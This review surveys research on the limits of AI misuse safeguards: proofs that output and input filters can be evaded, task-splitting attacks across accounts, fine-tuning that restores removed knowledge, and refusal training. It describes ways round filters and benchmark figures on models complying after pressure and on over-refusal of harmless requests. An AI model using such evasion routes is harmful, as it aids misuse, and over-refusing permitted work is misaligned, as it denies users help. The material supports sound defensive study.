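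Undecidability rules out only a method that works in every case. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out, and they have done so for some software. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that any finite set of rules for approving programs will fail to approve some safe ones. A cautious checker can therefore be reliable, as long as its owner accepts that it will reject some safe programs.

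Agents allow a more exact safeguard. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions without error if it sees every action before the agent takes it and can stop each one. A provider could use such a monitor to block an agent's order to a chemical supplier. The method fails when the forbidden action is giving someone text with a certain meaning, such as a chatbot's explanation to a burglar, because the monitor then has to judge what the text means.

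A second argument by Glukhov and colleagues does cover answers of limited length. A recipe translated into Finnish is the same recipe to someone who reads Finnish, so a filter based on meaning should treat both versions alike. If the reader might know any reversible way of rewriting text, and the model can carry it out, then any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one rewritten. A consistent filter would therefore have to forbid everything or permit everything.

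This proof shows less than it seems to, because it allows any kind of rewriting. For example, it allows a code in which "Good morning" stands for an entire manual, but a reader could decode that only with a codebook that already contained the manual. Glukhov and colleagues grant that a real attacker seldom knows which answers a filter will pass and would need a rewriting rule that works without this knowledge. They also exclude from the proof filters that read the request together with the answer.

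### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

Even a filter that judged every answer correctly would leave a gap, because people can combine answers. In Glukhov and colleagues' notation, a forbidden text w is

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each part e is permitted and S is the structure that joins them. A building manager might ask in separate conversations how to read a floor plan, how guards usually arrange their shifts and how long a certain lock resists force. Together the answers could help someone plan a burglary, but a filter that sees one conversation at a time never sees the combination.

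In the extreme case, the parts are single letters, and every forbidden text consists of permitted letters. The argument is weaker here because the user has to supply S, and anyone who can put the letters in the right order already has the text. Splitting up a task is therefore most useful to people who understand the whole but lack a component. It helps a beginner much less, unless the model will also explain how the components fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues think may sometimes happen.

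A provider can respond by looking at a user's requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how far this can succeed against someone who uses several accounts that the provider cannot connect. The paper assumes a defender who has unlimited computing power, a full record of all requests, and exact knowledge of which component each answer supplies, but who doesn't know which answers reach the same person. Three requests from three accounts may come from one attacker or from three strangers, and if the record is the same, the defender must act the same way in both cases, just as it must when a locksmith and a burglar send the same request.

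If the attacker gets only one attempt, whether the provider can block it without also blocking many innocent users depends on the accounts those users have. The provider can safely block a request from a new account if innocent users usually ask for the same components from long-standing accounts, but not if they often have new accounts too.

Retries remove the provider's advantage even in the favourable case. Each decision to allow or block a request helps the attacker learn what will pass, and a provider that wants to turn away very few innocent people has to let most requests through. If innocent and harmful requests look the same and the provider blocks 1 per cent of them, it stops at most 4 per cent of attempts at a task with four components. If it judges repeated requests afresh and the attacker retries each blocked component once, it stops only about 0.04 per cent.

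Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same components. They allowed a defence to block at most 1 per cent of those requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. All ten defences they tried either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. Because they selected tasks that could be split into permissible requests, the experiment doesn't show how many harmful tasks can be split this way. They argue that to do better, a provider needs something beyond the record of requests, such as reliable proof of identity, a charge for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks, however, reduce privacy and make access harder for honest users.

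### Filters with less computing power than the model

The results on undecidability hold even for a filter with unlimited time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked what a filter can achieve in a limited time. Providers use filters largely because they are cheaper and faster than the model. A filter as powerful as the model would lose that advantage, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

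In Ball and colleagues' main theorem, an efficient filter is a program that runs much faster than the model. Its designers may train it on real data and test requests on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters or internal workings. It must also let through nearly all harmless requests, since otherwise it could refuse everything.

The theorem depends on the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that takes moments to create but a preset amount of calculation to open. The steps of the calculation have to be done one after another, so using more computers doesn't make it faster. Cryptographers can seldom prove that a calculation is slow, so they assume it, usually because many people have tried and failed to speed it up, and then prove what follows from that assumption.

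The proof starts from any source of harmless requests that is varied enough. Ball and colleagues then define a second source, whose requests carry a hidden instruction protected by a puzzle. To a filter without time to open the puzzle, these requests look just like those from the first source. Finally, they define a model that does have the time, and that follows the instruction it finds. Any fast filter that could tell the two sources apart would also be a shortcut through the puzzle, and the assumption rules out such shortcuts. In symbols, every fast filter satisfies

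|Pr(pass a harmless request) − Pr(pass a harmful request)| ≤ ε,

where ε is tiny. A filter that passes 99 per cent of the harmless requests must therefore pass about 99 per cent of the harmful ones. The locksmith and the burglar now send different texts, but the filter has no time to discover the difference.

Other theorems cover stronger filters under different conditions. In the table, "polynomial time" means that a program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which is the usual formal standard for efficiency.

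| What the filter reads | Filters the theorem covers | Cryptographic assumption | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | None |
| The request | Any that run in polynomial time | Functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
| The request | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption | The model has a public key |
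| The request and the answer | Any that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Neither the filter nor the model can look up how harmful an answer is |

The result on answers, in the last row, holds even if the filter is no weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues show that for every model there is another of similar speed that gives harmful answers, which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's answers. They judge harm by what happens in the world after someone acts on an answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients.

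They also observe that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter for answers is easy to build. Harm is easy to recognise in many answers about crime. A burglar can use instructions only if he understands them, so a filter that can interpret text as well as he can is able to recognise them too. The theorem is more worrying for complicated code or long plans, whose effects may be hard to foresee from the text.

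### How far the proofs reach

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some model, every fast filter on requests fails. They do not prove that any chatbot now in use is such a model, and they concede that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they note that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. In 2016 a thief took more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that other researchers, inspired by the theorem, later got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a much simpler method that exploited the same gap in computing power between filter and model. The weakness therefore exists in at least some products, but neither the theorem nor that demonstration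 measures how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

Undecidability sets no minimum error rate for everyday use either. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden text and makes as few errors on harmless ones as desired. It passes a long list of common harmless texts and blocks everything else. No general method can produce the list, but because one exists, researchers have to measure how well real filters work by experiment rather than infer it from undecidability.

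A low average error can still hide a serious problem, because attackers choose their requests. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the least damage such an answer does. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ.

If 1 request in 200 comes from an attacker and 1 in 10 of those succeeds, a million requests produce 500 harmful answers, even though a filter with no other errors would be right 99.95 per cent of the time. Amer and colleagues therefore advise regulators to state a tolerable error rate, and the kind of use and attacker it assumes, instead of demanding that a system never produce a certain meaning.

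*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite dangerous requests instead of refusing them. If requests are placed on a line from 0 to 1 in order of danger, and everything below 0.5 is safe, a filter that leaves safe requests alone will not change 0.49, 0.499 or 0.4999. If it also gives similar requests similar rewrites, it cannot suddenly start changing them at 0.5, so a request exactly on the threshold passes through unchanged. Under further assumptions about how steeply the danger rises, a whole region of requests above the threshold stays unsafe after rewriting. A filter that refuses makes the sudden change that the proof excludes, and Bhatt and colleagues accept that their result does not cover such filters, checks on answers, or changes in training.

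In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely but never impossible, and that a filter with limited computing power cannot catch all the harmful answers that remain. When they gave their filters more chances to query a model, the share of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful answers by keywords that can also appear in warnings and refusals, so some of the remaining answers may not have been harmful. The probability of a harmful answer can also be above zero but too small to matter.

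*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that some request will get past any set of guardrails, but its proof does not support this. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, publicised the result in June 2026. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. It shows that the guardrails cannot prove that every program able to print a certain forbidden request is longer than some number n. A filter can block the request without any information about the length of such programs. For example, a rule that blocks every request meets all the conditions of the theorem, and no request gets past it. Every useful system may have a weakness, but showing this would need a different argument.

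### Judgment inside the model, or a higher cost of misuse

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone, and that a system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They apply this to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to have an AI without goals of its own check the actions of a more powerful one. If the checker is weaker, the theorems about filtering requests apply to it. If it is trustworthy and just as capable, Ball and colleagues see little reason to use the untrusted system.

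The theorems show that filtering from outside the model has gaps, but they do not show that putting judgment inside the model would close them. Refusal training attempts to put judgment there, and jailbreaks get round it. A detector that reads the model's activations, such as the one Zhao and colleagues built, lies between the two approaches. The theorems do not cover it, because it has access to the model's internals. If a model worked out a hidden instruction, the detector could in principle read the result without repeating the work, but it might not recognise the result as dangerous.

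The other response is to accept imperfect defenses and make misuse harder. Glukhov and colleagues argue from their own theorems that providers should treat harmful output as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Vassilev wants providers to keep searching for new weaknesses, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

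This works only if breaking a safeguard is hard for the people who would do harm. They may need very little skill to use a method that somebody else has published, even if discovering it took considerable skill. Vassilev warns that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in others that share it. A safeguard that was hard to break the first time can therefore be easy to break again until the provider repairs it. With an open-weight model, the provider cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

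## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards designed to withstand it. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it processes a small batch of text.

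These safeguards failed quickly because the knowledge was still in the parameters. A model cannot recite a text that was never in its training data, so someone who wants that text from it has to supply the material and train the model on it. To test how well removing data works, researchers flag the documents on a chosen domain, delete them or hide parts of them, and train a model from scratch on the rest. They then compare its knowledge of that domain and its general ability with those of a model trained on everything. Training from scratch is expensive, so most of the models in published experiments are far smaller than the leading chatbots.

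### An early filter for hate speech

The first filters of this kind were aimed at offensive language. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, started from 366 gigabytes of web text and a model already trained on it. They wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of views they wanted to remove, such as racist slogans. For each document d and phrase t, they had the model compute

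log p(t | d),

the log-probability that the phrase would follow the opening of the document. A racist slogan is a likelier continuation of a racist pamphlet than of a bread recipe, so a high value suggests that the document shares the slogan's view. They first applied a list of banned words and then removed every document that scored above −4 on any phrase, which left the collection 3.7 per cent smaller than the original.

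Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic output and did slightly worse on two standard language tests. But the filter was imprecise. Eleven people from the company checked a sample and judged 9 per cent of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7 per cent of those proposed for keeping. Of the documents proposed for removal, another 6 per cent discussed or opposed hateful views, and 83 per cent were harmless.

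### A filter for biology

O'Brien and colleagues studied dangerous knowledge rather than offensive views. As a proxy, they tested models on harmless facts closely related to those needed for a biological weapon, using a public set of exam questions called WMDP-Bio. A model that fails these questions probably lacks the more dangerous facts too, but passing them doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon.

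Their filter has two stages. First, a language model used 24,453 biology documents to compile a list of terms that suggest dangerous content. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the project, reports about 6,000 terms on the list and over 400 million documents in the training collection. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten, stay in the collection. A classifier then checks the rest and restores those it classifies as ordinary science. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

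The strictest version left out the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and deleted 5 per cent of the documents in that stage. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards deleting too much.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Multiple-choice questions were a poor test, because a program that always picked the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when random guessing would score 25. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the added test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Outside biology, they saw no overall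 loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons instead of a proxy. This preserved the model's useful abilities and cut its lead over random guessing on a test of harmful ones by a third, leaving two thirds of that lead in place.

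Outsiders know little about how much companies filter the training data of the models they release. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" about their training. O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

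### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on the kind of biology text they had taken out. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, as an honest user might do, quickly broke those safeguards but did not teach the filtered models any biology.

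O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the filtering at under 100 dollars if suitable text is available. O'Brien and colleagues expect that getting the text would be harder. The WMDP collections and their tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who has a computer but lacks the text, while doing little against a well-funded group with its own biologists.

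Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even this much resistance may not come from the filtering, and that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning. They base this on theory and on tests on the same models.

### Removing words instead of documents

One article in a popular training dataset describes growing vegetables without soil and briefly mentions salmonella. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the mention of salmonella or remove the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to label individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field.

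The experiments tested two ways of hiding a flagged token. Masking leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces the token with a blank placeholder so that the model never processes it. Across a range of settings, filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, while doing less damage to biology ability.

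The gap widened as models grew. Rathi and Radford measure the damage as

slowdown = C / C₀,

where C is the computation spent on training the filtered model and C₀ is the computation with which an unfiltered model would have learned to predict medical text equally well. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 when they filtered documents and over 7,000 when they removed tokens. The models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of them explained that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

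Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they kept virology in the data but filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has already learned those and improves on a subject by learning facts specific to it, so it loses more when those facts are filtered out.

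Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the successful models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would be enough to refuse a whole subject, but their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and block questions about the other.

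### Retraining costs on a common scale

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared several methods by measuring how much medical text an attacker needs before the model predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. They also introduced a method that uses the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes a sample of those documents less probable.

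| Model size (parameters) | Documents removed | Documents removed, then unlearning | Tokens removed | Documents removed, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens of medical text needed to undo each safeguard.*

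At the largest model size, suppression withstood attacks about 20 times as long as document filtering did, 2.09 million tokens compared with 0.10 million. Both are small amounts of text, equal to about 20 novels and one novel. On exam questions, suppression had also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the longest attacks on the two largest models.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models, but much of the difference probably comes from what each group measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their content. In Rathi and Radford's tests, which also measured prediction, document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text to undo as unlearning did, and token removal took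 13 times as much. Filtering was harder to undo than unlearning in both experiments, but how much harder depends heavily on the test.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on protein sequences instead of sentences. Developers usually release these models with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the largest models, but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80.

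### Why burglary is harder to filter than virology

All of these filters depend on finding the relevant text. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it somewhat weakens the model's general abilities. When Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, the filtered models became as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 per cent of its training.

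Labelling is easiest for narrow expert knowledge. Few documents outside the field contain two of the 6,000 terms on O'Brien and colleagues' list, and an advanced technique in virology may appear in only a handful of papers. A similar list for burglary would include "window", "alarm", "key" and "holiday", which are common in harmless documents. The facts a burglar needs are spread across detective novels, court reports, insurers' advice, lock reviews and complaints about neighbours. Deleting all these texts would remove much of what a model knows about houses and their occupants. Deleting half would achieve little because the other half repeats the same facts.

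Filtering single tokens helps when a dangerous passage sits inside a harmless document, but not when every sentence is harmless and the danger comes from combining them. Roland and colleagues warn that if a forbidden ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no method that can separate them. Nobody in these experiments tried to remove knowledge of an ordinary crime, so any estimate of how badly that would go is an inference.

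Some harmful assistance requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other groups that filtered toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to jailbreak. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent a model from writing phishing emails or encouraging someone to commit violence.

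Roland and colleagues propose separating knowledge that some users legitimately need instead of deleting it. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and arrange the training so that text on that subject mainly changes its own module. Switching off the module removes much of the model's ability in the subject, including some that it picked up from unlabelled text. When half the labels were missing, the model's ability in the forbidden subjects fell to that of an unfiltered model 60 per cent of the way through training. A company could offer a virology module to vetted laboratories and delete it before publishing the model's parameters. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

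### Looking things up and working them out

A model trained on data with dangerous knowledge removed can still use that knowledge when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their models trained on filtered data answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

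A chatbot with web search can find dangerous text on its own even if that text was removed from its training data, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes retrieval as a limit on everything developers do during training. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when the text is easy to find, the model adds little because the user could have searched for it too. This argument is reasonable for plain facts but weaker when the user needs help combining sources or troubleshooting. Their test does not settle the question, because the model only had to find an answer in a short passage, which is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

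Capable models may also need very little material to learn from. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages. They warn that a sufficiently large model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. The benefit of filtering would then start to shrink with model size instead of growing. The experiments on language models only went up to 6.9 billion parameters, so they cannot rule this out.

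Even then, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful, because a model missing a procedure must work it out at length in writing. If the model runs on a company's servers, the classifiers screening live traffic then have more text to judge. Someone running an open-weight model at home has no such classifier and can let the model reason for as long as they like.

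## Experiments on teaching models to refuse or to answer safely

If dangerous knowledge remains in a model, its developer can still train the model to withhold it. This training works on a finished model, and the developer can repeat it when the rules change.

### Examples, ratings and written rules

Models are usually trained to refuse in the same two stages as they are trained to follow instructions, first on sample dialogues and then on scored replies. In one sample dialogue, the assistant might refuse to tell a user how to get into a neighbour's house while she is on holiday, and in another it might help a user who has lost his own key.

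In the second stage, the scores can come from people or, as with GPT-4, from another model. A developer can also split its policy into clauses and score each reply against every clause, which gives more detailed feedback than a single verdict.

OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to reason over written rules before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI attaches the relevant rules to a request and instructs a model to consult them. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model that also has the rules discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining answers with the rules removed from the request, so it learns to apply the rules from memory. A written rule can cover cases that no sample dialogue contains, but the model must still decide whether the rule applies to an unfamiliar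 request.

### From a sample to every request

That decision can depend on tone. In an example from OpenAI, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical figures about igniting fireworks, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same figures. Models also make the opposite mistake of refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a reply from Meta's Llama 2 to someone who wanted to "kill" a Python process, a running computer program. Llama 2 declined to help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

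Some models are far more sensitive to framing than others. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares how often models refuse the same biology research requests in five framings. Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost none of them in four framings and 87 per cent in the fifth. Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 94 per cent in every framing, including at least 83 per cent of the requests labelled benign. There were only 12 benign requests, each sent five times.

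Whether a model refuses a request also depends partly on chance. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless requests that a model had refused and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 2 and 15 per cent of these requests got both refusals and answers. Jordan treats these shares as rough because they depend heavily on how borderline replies are handled.

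A model may also comply later in a conversation after first refusing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often agents that have refused a dangerous request later carry it out under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in at most 10 per cent of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 47 per cent and Mistral Large 3 in 60 per cent. Al Hasan and Biswas, who tested only English, warn that a model's safeguards often work differently in other languages.

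Training a model to be helpful works against training it to refuse, and adding many refusals can lead to over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports a severe case in small models that had previously answered most harmless questions. After standard training on safety examples, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 fully answered only 24 per cent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 30 per cent. Training that aimed to teach broader safety principles raised these shares to 42 and 54 per cent.

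### Two error rates

Since a model that refuses everything is useless, researchers measure two kinds of error:

compliance rate = harmful requests that get harmful help ÷ all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Al Hasan and Biswas estimated compliance and over-refusal rates for 21 open-weight models. On one test set, Llama 3 8B had a compliance rate of 0.30 per cent and an over-refusal rate of 11.12 per cent, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1 7B were 29.71 per cent and 0.26 per cent.

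Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests like those in the test, of which 100 are harmful. DeepSeek would answer about 30 of the harmful requests and refuse 26 of the harmless ones. Llama would answer fewer than one harmful request but refuse about 1,100 harmless ones. Switching from DeepSeek to Llama would add about 37 wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, it would add about 370. Which model is better therefore depends on how common misuse is and how much damage a harmful answer does.

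Making a given model more cautious may well reduce its compliance with harmful requests but increase its refusals of harmless ones, while better training can apparently reduce both errors. Qwen 2.5 7B had lower rates than Llama on both measures, complying with 0.16 per cent of harmful requests and refusing 0.80 per cent of harmless ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, complying with 12 per cent of harmful requests and refusing 41 per cent of harmless ones. Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated.

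*SSP-Bench* (2026) seems to show the opposite, reporting a strong correlation (0.84) between a model's safety score and its over-refusal rate. The studies may differ because they define safety differently. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless answer to a harmful request as safe, while *SSP-Bench* links over-refusal to how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that is generally reluctant to answer will refuse more requests, whether harmful or harmless. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which covers national security and public safety, no model kept both harmful compliance below 15 per cent and over-refusal below 2 per cent.

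### Scores for current models

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a widely used collection of harmful requests for testing whether models comply. Two other collections test over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are unsafe. *OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates harmless requests on a large scale. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was possible, as when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

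In August 2026, Jordan sent six models the harmless questions from XSTest and the hardest part of OR-Bench. He also sent them requests from StrongREJECT and HarmBench, which, like SORRY-Bench, test how models respond to harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 + 1.2 | 6.2 + 17.4 | 80.8 + 16.3 | 59.7 + 34.6 |
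| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 97.4 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 97.4 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 94.9 | 82.2 |

*Percentage of requests that the model refused. For Claude Opus 5, the second number is the percentage that the provider's classifier blocked.*

On its own, Opus 5 refused few of the OR-Bench requests, but the classifier raised the total to almost 24 per cent. Readers who see only the total might blame refusal training for errors that came mostly from the classifier. On HarmBench, counting only the model's own refusals makes Opus 5 look much weaker than the whole system. The replies to harmful requests that were not counted as refusals were not necessarily harmful. Jordan counted a refusal only if two grading models agreed, so the rest include disputed replies and may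 include safe completions.

XSTest no longer separates the leading models. AIMS's *XSTest*, a page from a Stanford group that catalogues tests, marks it as saturated. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists XSTest scores from November 2025 of between 0.95 and 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, for six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. On HarmBench, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 only 0.40. The XSTest paper had cautioned that a good result does not prove a general strength, partly because the test's questions are short, simple and in English.

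Specialist work can still trigger many refusals. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 17 per cent of a set of medical exam questions, while three comparison models refused at most 0.4 per cent on the written tests. Fable 5 answered 97 per cent of the remaining questions correctly. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 per cent of its items. Anthropic's system attributed nearly all of these refusals to prohibited cyber content. The older Opus 5 had refused 64 per cent, so the problem seems to be shrinking, but a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed these refusals.

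### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI moved from refusal training to safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. The test is now whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", rather than whether the request seeks advice on wrongdoing. A model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions specific enough to follow. If the user says they intend to harm someone, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

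In the first stage of this training, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, one scoring model rates each reply for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A reply with a serious violation gets a safety score (s) of 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. Offering useful alternatives or explaining a refusal well also counts towards the helpfulness score (h).

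Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score, h, multiplied by a safety score, s, and someone asks how to defeat a common burglar alarm. Full instructions might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of why alarms fail and how owners can prevent it might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would favour the explanation over the other two. But a reply that went slightly too far, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, would get a higher reward of 0.72. Extra helpfulness can therefore make up for a minor violation, depending on how much the safety model lowers s for it.

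OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. It first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with o3, which had refusal training. GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. This second comparison is weaker evidence about the method, because GPT-5 is also more capable and had different training data.

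The unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, OpenAI's grader rated 15 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43 per cent of o3's. The safe replies became more helpful, especially to malicious requests, where the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing. However, OpenAI averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, so the averages for two models may cover somewhat different requests.

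OpenAI also asked outside reviewers, who weren't shown its policy, to compare replies to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's replies as safe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. The gain in helpfulness therefore doesn't depend only on OpenAI's definition of a good answer.

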